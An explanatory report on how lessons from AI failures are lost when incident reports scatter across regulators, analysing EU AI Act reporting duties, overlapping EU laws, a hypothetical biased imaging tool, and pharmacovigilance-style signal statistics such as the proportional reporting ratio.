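# How learning from AI failures is lost when reports are scattered across regulators

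## What incident reports are for and where learning can be lost

Incident reporting means sending an account of a failure to someone who can act on it, usually a public authority. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have relied on it for decades, but it is newer to AI. When Wei and Heim (2025) surveyed the field in July 2025 for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that other firms build into their own products. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

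A medicines regulator is responsible for harmful drugs, whoever takes them, but AI has no single equivalent. When an AI system fails, the report may go to a health regulator, a bank supervisor, a data protection authority or nobody, depending mostly on where the system was being used. Different regulators could then hold reports of the same underlying fault, with no one reading them together.

### Basic terms

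The OECD wrote definitions that several other bodies have borrowed. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The paper counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as hazards.

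The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts submissions from anyone, however, counts near misses as incidents (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). This choice matters because near misses are common, and an authority that collects only reports of serious harm misses most of what went wrong. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

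Three more terms come from the study of reports in bulk. A signal is evidence in a set of reports that a product and a kind of harm may be linked, strong enough to justify investigation. Exposure is how much people use a system, and so how many chances it has to cause harm. Under-reporting is the share of real incidents that never reach a database. The last two explain why a raw count of reports says so little:

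number of reports = exposure × harms per use × share of harms that people report

If reports about a chatbot double in a year, the chatbot may have got worse, twice as many people may be using it, or a newspaper story may have prompted users to complain. Even very good reporting systems have this problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) cites NASA's warning that the voluntary aviation reports NASA collects cannot yield a total frequency or a stable trend.

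### One fault in many products

Suppose a company sells a language model that summarises documents, and after an update the model occasionally drops the word "not". In a hospital, "not allergic to penicillin" becomes "allergic to penicillin", and a patient gets a less effective antibiotic. A bank's software records a loan default that never happened. A recruitment tool wrongly reports that a candidate has a criminal conviction. The three organisations bought their products from different vendors, and possibly none of them knows that all three products use the same model.

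Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one shared component causes failures in different places. Users may know no more about that component than buyers do. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that general-purpose models can power applications without users knowing it.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal study of the problem in AI to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that decision-makers who each sensibly adopt the same scoring rule can leave society worse off than if they had used noisier, independent judgements, because they all make the same mistakes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports tests of how often AI agents working on the same task failed together. In the most extreme arrangement, where one copy of a model handed its work to another copy, the odds of one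 failing were about 784 times higher if the other had failed. The second copy worked from the first one's output, which could explain some of that increase. But agents that worked side by side without seeing each other's output also failed together, and the odds were about 18 times higher even when their models came from different vendors. Some of this is presumably because some tasks are hard for any model.

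AI failures can share a cause even when the systems come from different suppliers. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies made more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. It is an open question whether this holds outside finance. If it does, matching reports by vendor or even model name will miss some failures that share a cause.

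### Three purposes that pull against each other

People want incident reports so they can learn why something failed and prevent it from happening again, there or elsewhere, hold someone accountable for the harm, and respond quickly, for example by switching off a dangerous system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* lists versions of all three purposes, along with public trust, among the aims of the reporting duty in the EU's AI Act.

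People have reason not to write reports that could be used to punish them. Wei and Heim found that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare in practice, because the two aims call for opposite designs. In Denmark, for example, freedom-of-information law forced the aviation authority in 1997 to reveal the contents of occurrence reports. Airlines and other operators protested, and by 1998 the number of reports had dropped to half the 1996 level, according to a presentation by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). Parliament changed the law in 2001, and Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes the new system, which obliged people to report but promised them confidentiality and no punishment. Two yearly totals from one small country prove little by themselves, but the timing fits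 the reasons people elsewhere give for not reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports that courts could not obtain.

Confidential systems are not necessarily better. NASA's system for American aviation has received more than two million reports since 1975, but when the railway regulator copied it, only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined. Accountability can also reduce harm without anyone learning much. Wei and Heim cite a study that found identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average in US states that required firms to notify the attorney general of data breaches, possibly because firms became more careful.

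Acting quickly after an incident can also make it harder to learn from. An organisation that reports within days rarely knows the cause yet, and an engineer who repairs the system the same afternoon may overwrite the logs that would have shown it.

### The chain from event to lesson

Between a failure and a lesson that prevents the next one lie eight steps. Each can break, as the model that drops "not" shows.

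1. Someone notices the harm. (The patient recovers slowly and no one asks why.)
2. Someone attributes it to an AI system. (The ward doctor blames a colleague's typing.)
3. Someone reports it. (The hospital's lawyer advises against putting anything in writing.)
4. An authority records it. (The form has no field for the model, so a clerk enters "documentation error".)
5. Someone links the record to similar ones. (The hospital, bank and recruitment cases sit with three authorities.)
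6. Someone recognises a signal. (An analyst has all three cases but takes them for coincidence.)
7. Someone acts. (The regulator has power over the hospital and none over the model's developer.)
8. Someone tells the others at risk. (The developer corrects the hospital's version and leaves its other customers in the dark.)

Scattering reports across regulators threatens the fifth step most directly, but it can also harm earlier steps. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies run at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Bommasani and colleagues expect fragmented processes to tire out the people who file reports.

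Having many places to report is not bad in itself, however, because different people know different things and use the channel they know. One study of aircraft striking birds and other wildlife, which Wei and Heim also discuss, estimated that 91% of collisions were reported to the US aviation regulator. Most reports came through one main system and at least ten others contributed, but the regulator kept them all in one database. Reports from air traffic staff added detail to another 7% of the records.

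### Who receives the reports

Four older kinds of authority may receive a report about an AI failure, and lawmakers set up each to investigate a different question. Newer AI authorities may also receive reports. In the EU, these are the national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules including the AI Act, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems.

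| Authority | The question it exists to ask | What it might make of the dropped "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Did an organisation handle personal data lawfully? | A recruiter held inaccurate data about a candidate |
| Platform regulator | Does an online service control the risks that it creates or spreads? | Probably nothing, unless the false summaries circulate online |
| Product safety authority | Is this product dangerous enough to correct or withdraw? | Hospital software malfunctioned, if it counts as a medical device |
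| Sector regulator | Does this bank, hospital or airline operate safely and soundly? | A bank has weak controls over its lending |
| AI authority | Does this AI system or model meet the AI rules? | A possible serious incident, if the system and the harm both fall within the law |

Every entry in the right-hand column is a reasonable reading of the facts, but only the last one starts from the AI system. The authorities also define "incident" differently. According to the Commission's draft guidance, EU medical-device law counts any malfunction or deterioration in a device's performance, while EU network-security law counts an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A model that drops a word has clearly malfunctioned, but lawyers could disagree about whether it has compromised anyone's data under the network-security definition.

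Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied rules in twenty places, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Four in five of the governing bodies they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. When a government routes AI reports through an existing channel, the same kinds of events usually trigger a report as before. An AI failure may then not have to be reported, however bad its consequences, if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

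### The claim and its rival

Scattering reports across authorities may stop anyone from seeing that separate failures share a cause. Schwab and colleagues write that a harm visible only in aggregate, such as one failure appearing across several models, "has no addressee anywhere in the sample", because no rule they found creates a body responsible for looking at all the reports together. Their finding is about legal texts, so it shows that nobody has a duty to look for such harms but doesn't show that there were any to find.

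Scattering explains a missed lesson only if at least two authorities received reports of the same fault, the reports were detailed enough for someone to match them, and a single authority holding them all would probably have noticed the pattern. A case in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) shows why the last condition matters. The paper tested ten incidents against a set of criteria for deciding which deserve international attention. One involved non-consensual sexual deepfakes from the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. Individually, the images fell below the threshold, and the case passed it only when the researchers assessed them as a group. An authority that judges reports one at a time would miss that pattern even if it held every report.

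The main rival explanation is that most learning is lost much earlier, because nobody notices or reports the failure. The best numbers come from American hospitals. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) took harm events its own reviewers had identified among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, and checked whether the hospitals had recorded them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that half had gone unrecorded. Staff often did not regard the event as harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did record. The recorded share was still higher than in 2012, when HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* put it at 14%.

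A companion study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examined whether the 94 recorded events were reported outside the hospital. Hospitals reported 5 of the 15 events that federal or state rules required them to report, and voluntarily reported another 7. If the 94 events were about half the total, there were roughly 190, and only 12 of those, or about 6%, were reported to anyone outside the hospital. Reorganizing the authorities could not have linked the other 178, because no authority received them. These numbers are small, particularly the 15, but far more events went unreported than reported.

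How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. Software, unlike patients, produces logs, and developers run automated monitors over them. Yet people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the known incidents in generative AI cloud services, according to research that Sidhu and colleagues cite, and that figure excludes incidents that neither caught. Ordinary users seldom go to an authority. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. The OECD acknowledges on its *AI Incidents* page that the incidents reported in the media and academic publications are probably a small subset of the total.

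Under-reporting and scattering can both cause learning to be lost, and they interact. Suppose only 12 of 190 reports about one fault reach regulators. Twelve similar reports in one office are hard to miss, but if they are spread evenly over four authorities, each receives three, which a busy official could easily put down to chance. If all 190 had arrived, each authority would have had nearly fifty and could have found the fault alone. Under-reporting may therefore lose more learning than scattering does, and also be the reason scattering matters.

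## What the reporting rules require when read side by side

Whether reports about one fault end up in different offices depends first on what the law requires people to report, and to whom. The European Union is a useful example because at least eight of its laws can require someone to report a failure that involves AI.

### Article 73 of the AI Act

The main reporting duty in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for sensitive tasks listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, a lift or a toy, that is regulated under one of the laws listed in Annex I.

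Providers of these systems must report serious incidents. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination
- serious harm to property or the environment

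The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident happened. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, normally allows up to 15 days from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement", meaning unlawful harm to people in several member states. Within these limits, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

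Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate the incident and to tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect the search for the cause. An engineer who repairs the system the same afternoon and overwrites the logs would probably break that rule.

The deployer often learns of the harm first. Article 26(5) requires deployers to immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours, and if the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. An authority may therefore receive two reports of the same event, one from the deployer and one from the provider, and must recognise the duplicate before counting incidents.

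The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. *AI Act Incident Notification*, a commentary written before the Act was final, questioned whether everyone would agree on what counts as one. The draft guidance settles some cases. For example, it treats an imaging tool as an indirect cause of harm if the tool misreads a scan and the doctor then makes a wrong diagnosis. But it excludes harm that results from unexpected user errors, which gives providers an argument against reporting whenever a person made the final decision.

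The draft is narrowest on fundamental rights. The Act's definition covers any breach of the protective rules, but the draft would make a breach reportable only if it interferes significantly with people's rights on a large scale. The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. Yet the same document lists early detection of harmful patterns as an aim of the reporting duty. If a hiring tool rejected one qualified woman, nobody would have to report it. The provider or employer would have to discover that the tool rejects women in general, because the authority would not yet have received any reports.

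The definition of a widespread infringement comes closest to describing a common-cause failure. One version covers unlawful practices with common features that harm people in at least three member states at the same time, but only if the same operator committed all of them. If three firms' products fail because they contain the same model, the failures are, on a plain reading, three separate incidents involving three operators.

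### Injuries under one law, rights under another

Under Article 73(10) of the AI Act, makers of AI medical devices report only infringements of fundamental rights, while they report deaths and injuries under the older medical-device rules. Paragraph 9 applies the same limit to providers of Annex III systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Presumably the aim was to spare companies from reporting the same incident twice.

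The draft guidance applies paragraph 9 to energy, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure, which already have duties under EU directives on network security and the resilience of critical services, and to financial firms, which report technology failures under a separate law. One of its examples is an AI system that decides where to cut power when supply runs short. If the system uses a proxy for household income and repeatedly cuts off poor districts, the discrimination is reportable under the AI Act. If it blacks out a whole city by mistake, the AI Act does not require a report, because the other laws already require one.

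The draft may exempt more than the Act does. Paragraph 9 exempts providers that have equivalent duties, whereas the draft exempts systems by sector. Suppose a power company buys its software from a vendor that has no duties under the network-security rules. The Act's wording seems to oblige that vendor to report every kind of serious incident, but the draft would require it to report only infringements of rights.

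This split does less damage than it might, because the Act often sends both kinds of report to the same authority. Under Article 74, the authority that already supervises medical devices normally also supervises the AI in them, and financial supervisors normally do the same for AI used by banks. Unless a member state chooses otherwise, a medical-device authority could hold both the injury reports and the rights reports about one imaging tool, but not the bank supervisor's report about a lending tool that uses the same model. The Act therefore tends to separate reports about a component that many products share, even though it tends to keep reports about each product together.

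Article 73 does not cover AI components in motor vehicles, aircraft or marine equipment, which come under those industries' own laws. The EU moved machinery into this group in 2026, but by August 2028 the Commission must add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect Article 73.

### Who must pass reports on

Other paragraphs of Article 73 help counter the scattering of reports. Under paragraph 7, a market surveillance authority that receives a report about fundamental rights must inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. Since July 2026, Article 77 has also obliged these bodies and the market surveillance authorities to cooperate closely and to exchange information where effective supervision requires it. A rights body can request the documents it needs for its work, but it has to know that they exist.

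Paragraph 11, which is more important, requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. If they follow the law, the Commission will hear of every incident that companies report to them under Article 73. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Schwab and colleagues, whose sample includes the EU, that nowhere in their sample is there anybody to report a harm to if it is visible only in aggregate.

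The claim still holds in a weaker form. Paragraph 11 has the Commission receive the notifications but does not require it to compare them. In the draft guidance, the section on the Commission's role is a single unfinished line about informing other authorities and an alert system. The Commission also receives no more than the national authorities did, which, because of paragraphs 9 and 10, leaves out deaths and injuries from AI medical devices and many failures in infrastructure and finance. The notifications go through the EU's rapid alert procedure for dangerous products, which calls for details of a product's origin and supply chain. A Commission official might therefore be able to trace failures to a shared model, though no one is required to do so.

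Article 90 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires the Commission and the member states to monitor a shared database for trends, patterns and signals that may reveal new risks. Article 88 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in certain less serious incidents. The AI Act requires providers to monitor their own high-risk systems after sale, but it has no equivalent of either article. The medical device duty has itself been slow to take effect. The part of the database for incident reports was not among the first to become compulsory in May 2026.

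Some AI incident reports will go to the European Union's AI Office before they reach a national authority. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and made the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of systems. The first group is systems that contain a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or by another company in its corporate group. Exceptions to this group include medical devices, critical infrastructure and parts of finance and policing. The second group is systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75(1a), providers of high-risk systems in either group report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the relevant information to a national authority.

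That authority is in the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated, which may not be where the harm occurred. Suppose an American company with a representative in Ireland sells a hiring tool that discriminates against applicants in Portugal. The AI Office must inform the Irish market surveillance authority. Article 75(1a) does not require it to inform the Portuguese one, although a Portuguese equality body might still hear of the case because Article 73(7) continues to apply.

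Putting these reports in one office should help when one developer's own products share a fault. It does not help with the model that drops the word "not", because the hospital, the bank and the recruiter bought their products from vendors that had not developed the model, and reports about such products still go to national authorities.

The AI Office may also face limits on combining its files with others. The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Under a recital in the EU's Omnibus, officials may use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. Article 75a(8) also restricts the use of information the AI Office collects through its investigative powers to the purposes of the AI Act. That restriction may not cover incident reports, which arrive under a different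 article. Still, an official who wanted to match an AI incident with a platform investigation would have reason to consult a lawyer first.

### Reports from model developers

Companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty. The Act calls these models "with systemic risk" and presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that Article 55(1)(c) requires their providers to track serious incidents and to report them, along with possible corrective measures, without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

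The article sets no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, does. Signatories make an initial report within:

- 2 days, if their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of the model itself
- 10 days, for a death
- 15 days, for serious harm to health, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment

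They send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 73, whose definition requires harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. That may reassure some lawyers, but it offers much less protection than the confidentiality and freedom from punishment that Denmark promised in aviation.

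Of all the AI Act's duties, the one in Article 55 offers the best chance of catching a common-cause failure, because it applies to the model's developer. A developer that receives complaints from a hospital supplier, a bank and a recruiter can see that they concern the same model. Article 25(4) obliges model suppliers and the makers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and help that the makers need to comply with the Act, but it does not require the makers to report failures to the developer. Whether they do depends on their contracts and on whether they suspect the model. Article 55 also does not apply to a model too small to count as a systemic risk, however many products contain it.

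### What applies in December 2026

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably covers no incidents yet. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, but not Article 73, which is in another chapter. The postponed sections take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, it is hard to see which systems could legally count as high-risk, and so which incidents a provider would have to report. This is an inference from the wording, and a court could read it differently. The deployers' duty to report is more clearly postponed, because it comes from Article 26(5), which is in one of the postponed sections.

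Many systems will remain exempt even after those dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them later. The European Union applies this exemption to whole product lines, so a manufacturer that sells one unit of an imaging tool before August 2028 can keep selling identical units for years without the new duties. Software changes often, so many older tools will presumably lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but it is unclear whether this includes systems for public hospitals.

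The guidance is late as well. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but a draft and a reporting template did not appear until 26 September. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November, especially examples of how the duty overlaps with other reporting rules. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* expected a final version to apply from August 2026. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the Omnibus was published in late July, described it as still unpublished, and there is no sign that it has appeared since. The draft leaves most of the overlap with other laws to "a later point".

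Not all the national offices are ready either. Each of the 27 member states must name a single point of contact for the AI Act. When the Future of Privacy Forum checked the Commission's list, five had notified it of theirs and three more had done so provisionally.

Only the reporting duty on developers of the most powerful models is clearly in operation. It took effect in August 2025, though developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission published the template for these reports in November 2025. OpenAI has told the AI Office about one incident, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that similar incidents may not be reportable in future.

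### Duties under other EU laws

For most AI failures, the older laws are the only ones that can currently require a report. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and the EU's NIS2 directive covers network security. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the technology of banks, insurers and other financial firms, and the General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products that have no safety law of their own. The newest duty comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

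| Law | What triggers a report | First deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement) | Market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with a model with systemic risk | No undue delay (2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
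| GDPR | Security breach affecting personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
| NIS2 | Significant incident at an essential or important organisation | 24 hours | National cybersecurity response team or other competent authority |
| DORA | Major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after the firm classes it as major, at most 24 after discovery | Financial supervisor |
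| Medical Device Regulation | Serious incident with a device | 15 days (10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health, 2 for a serious public health threat) | Medical-device authority |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Accident in which a product causes death or serious harm to health | No undue delay | Product safety authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours | National cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
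| Digital Services Act | No general incident duty; suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Promptly | Police or courts |

Most of these triggers are events such as a data leak, a service outage, a break-in by an attacker or an injury caused by a product. An AI system that runs smoothly but gives wrong answers may set off none of them. For example, a bank whose lending model turns away good customers has had no outage or data breach. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but its duty to notify applies to security breaches, so wrong conclusions about a person usually reach a data protection authority only if that person complains.

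The Digital Services Act has the largest gap relative to its reach. The biggest platforms must assess the risks they create at least once a year and publish reports about them, and hosting services must alert the police to suspected threats to life. Neither duty requires a platform to tell its regulator when a recommendation algorithm malfunctions.

Other failures don't have to be reported to anyone under any of the nine rows. For example, a travel company's chatbot that runs on a small model and gives customers wrong visa rules is not high-risk, injures nobody and leaks no data. Most near misses don't have to be reported either. NIS2 is a partial exception, since it also covers incidents that were capable of causing severe disruption.

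When several rows apply, by contrast, a single incident can be split among several reports. If attackers take over an AI system at a hospital, steal records and delay an operation, the hospital may have to file one report within 24 hours and another within 72, to different authorities. The manufacturer may have to file two more. Each report covers a different aspect of the attack. The Commission has proposed a single entry point for several of these reports.

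### An imaging tool that misses disease in one ethnic group

Suppose the high-risk rules already apply in full, and hospitals in several countries use an AI tool to look for tumours in scans. The tool misses 5% of tumours in most patients but 10% in patients from one ethnic minority, and no one knows this yet.

The tool misses a tumour in a woman from the minority. Her doctor trusts the result, and she starts treatment six months late. If someone later re-examines the scan and blames the tool, the manufacturer must report a serious incident to the medical-device authority within 15 days. The report describes one missed tumour and may well omit her ethnicity. The manufacturer could also argue that no tool finds every tumour and that this one performed as documented.

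Suppose every miss produces a report even so. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, 900 belong to the majority and 100 to the minority. The tool misses tumours in 45 majority patients (5%) and 10 minority patients (10%). An official who saw only the reports would count more than four times as many majority patients and might conclude that the tool worked well for the minority. To compare the miss rates, the official needs to know how many patients in each group had tumours that the tool could have missed. None of the reporting rules requires a manufacturer to supply those numbers with each report.

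The AI Act treats the discrimination separately. EU law bans racial discrimination in healthcare, and a tool that fails one racial group twice as often might infringe that ban, although a court would have to decide whether a difference in error rates is enough. If it is, and the effect is large enough to meet the draft guidance's threshold, the manufacturer must report the infringement to the authority the member state has chosen for this purpose. That authority then notifies the Commission and the bodies that protect fundamental rights.

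But the manufacturer has to discover the difference first, and for that it needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. In 2026 the European Union eased this restriction with a new Article 4a, which lets providers of high-risk systems, and deployers such as hospitals, process such data if that is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The article does not oblige hospitals to look for bias. No other party may receive or access the data, and whoever holds them must delete them once the bias is corrected. Two hospitals with a few dozen minority patients each therefore could not use Article 4a to pool their records, even if neither had enough patients to be sure of the difference alone, though they could presumably still exchange totals.

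The remaining authorities would receive nothing. The data protection authority gets no breach report because the tool has exposed no personal data. NIS2 does not apply because the hospital's systems kept running. Article 75 excludes the tool from the AI Office's exclusive supervision because it is a medical device, even if its maker also developed the model inside. The AI Office would get a direct report only if the tool used a model with systemic risk and that model's developer linked the model to the harm.

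The medical-device authority receives reports of missed tumours, the rights bodies may hear about discrimination, and the Commission may eventually hold a record of each, one in a medical database and the other in a product alert. In many countries, one authority would receive both kinds of report directly. But nobody routinely receives the error rate for each group, which connects the two. Merging the authorities would not produce that figure, because someone would still have to collect it in the hospitals.

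Under the law as it stands in December 2026, only the reports of missed tumours are clearly compulsory.

### Rules outside the EU

Other governments have written less. Schwab and colleagues compared rules from twenty jurisdictions up to 30 July 2026. They read the primary texts one provision at a time and recorded the absence of a rule as a finding when they could confirm it. They found 27 provisions on incident reporting. Few set a fixed deadline, and none requires anyone to group incidents by root cause. The study also covered risk assessment, evaluation and prohibitions, and only 22% of the provisions across all four subjects were in binding law. Many of the rest are guidance or strategy documents that a company can ignore without penalty.

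The twenty do not include the United States or China, but the lack of a leading AI developer at home does not seem to explain the gaps. In a comparison of Californian and EU law that Schwab and colleagues cite, Gomez and colleagues found the same gaps: no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case because its harm would be irreversible.

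No EU rule requires anyone to group incidents or compare reports across sectors. This matters most when a fault in a general-purpose model appears in a hospital, a bank and a recruitment firm.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies on its existing regulators. *AI Incident Reporting* (2024), by the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, found that some regulators would collect some reports of AI failures, but that the government department responsible for AI had no central, up-to-date picture of them. The think tank was most worried about incidents that fit no regulator's remit, such as failures of the most capable general-purpose models, mistakes by the government's own AI (wrongly stopping someone's benefits, for example), and misuse of AI in disinformation campaigns or weapons development. It recommended that the department build the capacity to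 monitor incidents, starting with a pilot database.

In all three examples, the main problem is that no report exists. The British study therefore supports the rival explanation, that learning is lost before reports can scatter, at least as much as it supports the claim about scattering. The study also predates most current AI agents. Like the comparison of twenty jurisdictions, it infers from the system's design what regulators would miss and does not follow actual reports through the system.

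### What authorities do with the reports

Organisations can fall well short of what the rules require, as the American hospitals did when they failed to make most of their compulsory reports to outside bodies. An authority can also neglect the reports it receives, and a law that makes the Commission a recipient does not affect how many analysts it hires.

Officials can also do more than the law requires. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the AI Office presented a review of recent developments in AI, including incidents, to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside advisers. Article 73 did not require this. National authorities can also call one another about a suspicious product without a legal duty to do so, and some probably do. Nobody can know yet how often they will compare AI incidents, because the first compulsory reports about most high-risk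 systems are at least a year away.

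## What calculation shows about splitting reports between databases

Until regulators hold real AI reports that someone can compare, researchers can only calculate what is lost by keeping those reports apart. The methods come from pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of reports of harm from medicines after they go on sale. Medicines regulators often do not know how many people took a drug.

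### Comparing one product with the rest

Disproportionality analysis does not need the missing exposure figures because it compares reports with other reports. It checks whether a kind of harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about all other products in the database.

In an invented example, four authorities hold 10,000 reports of AI failures between them, and 240 of these concern the model that drops the word "not". Only 12 of the 240 describe a dropped word, because people complain about other things too. Among the 9,760 reports about other models, 196 describe a dropped word.

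| | Dropped word | Other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model | a = 12 | b = 228 | 240 |
| All other models | c = 196 | d = 9,564 | 9,760 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the first row's share of dropped words by the second row's:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 5.00% ÷ 2.01% = 2.49

Twelve reports could be bad luck, so the analyst also calculates a 95% interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the counts:

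standard error = √[1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)] = 0.290

interval = 2.49 ÷ e^(1.96 × 0.290) to 2.49 × e^(1.96 × 0.290) = 1.41 to 4.40

A PRR of 1 would mean the model is no different from the others. The whole interval lies above 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the count of 12 reports, because 1/a makes up 0.083 of the 0.084 under the square root. Adding thousands of reports about other models would therefore barely narrow the interval.

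Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, tried the method on British reports of side effects. They counted a result as a signal if there were at least 3 reports, the PRR was at least 2 and chi-squared was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the model and the failure were unrelated. If they are unrelated, it exceeds 4 by chance a little less than 5% of the time. In the example it is 10.3, so the result meets all three criteria. Some analysts prefer a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, which Candore, Monzon and colleagues used for European drug reports in *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*. It divides a/b by c/d and is 2.57 in the example.

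Evans and colleagues found 481 signals among 15 new drugs. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and the remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

A PRR of 2.49 does not mean that the model drops words 2.49 times as often as its rivals. If the model's developer halved every other kind of failure, and reports of those failures also halved, the PRR would rise to about 4.7 even though the model dropped no more words than before.

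The PRR is also unstable when there are very few reports. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a single report where 0.01 would be expected. The raw ratio is 100, but a simple Bayesian model, which assumes that most products are unremarkable, reduces it to 2.94. This adjustment towards the typical value is called shrinkage.

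The Bayesian measure that the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala uses is the information component. A simple version of the formula, as *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, gives it, is:

information component = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

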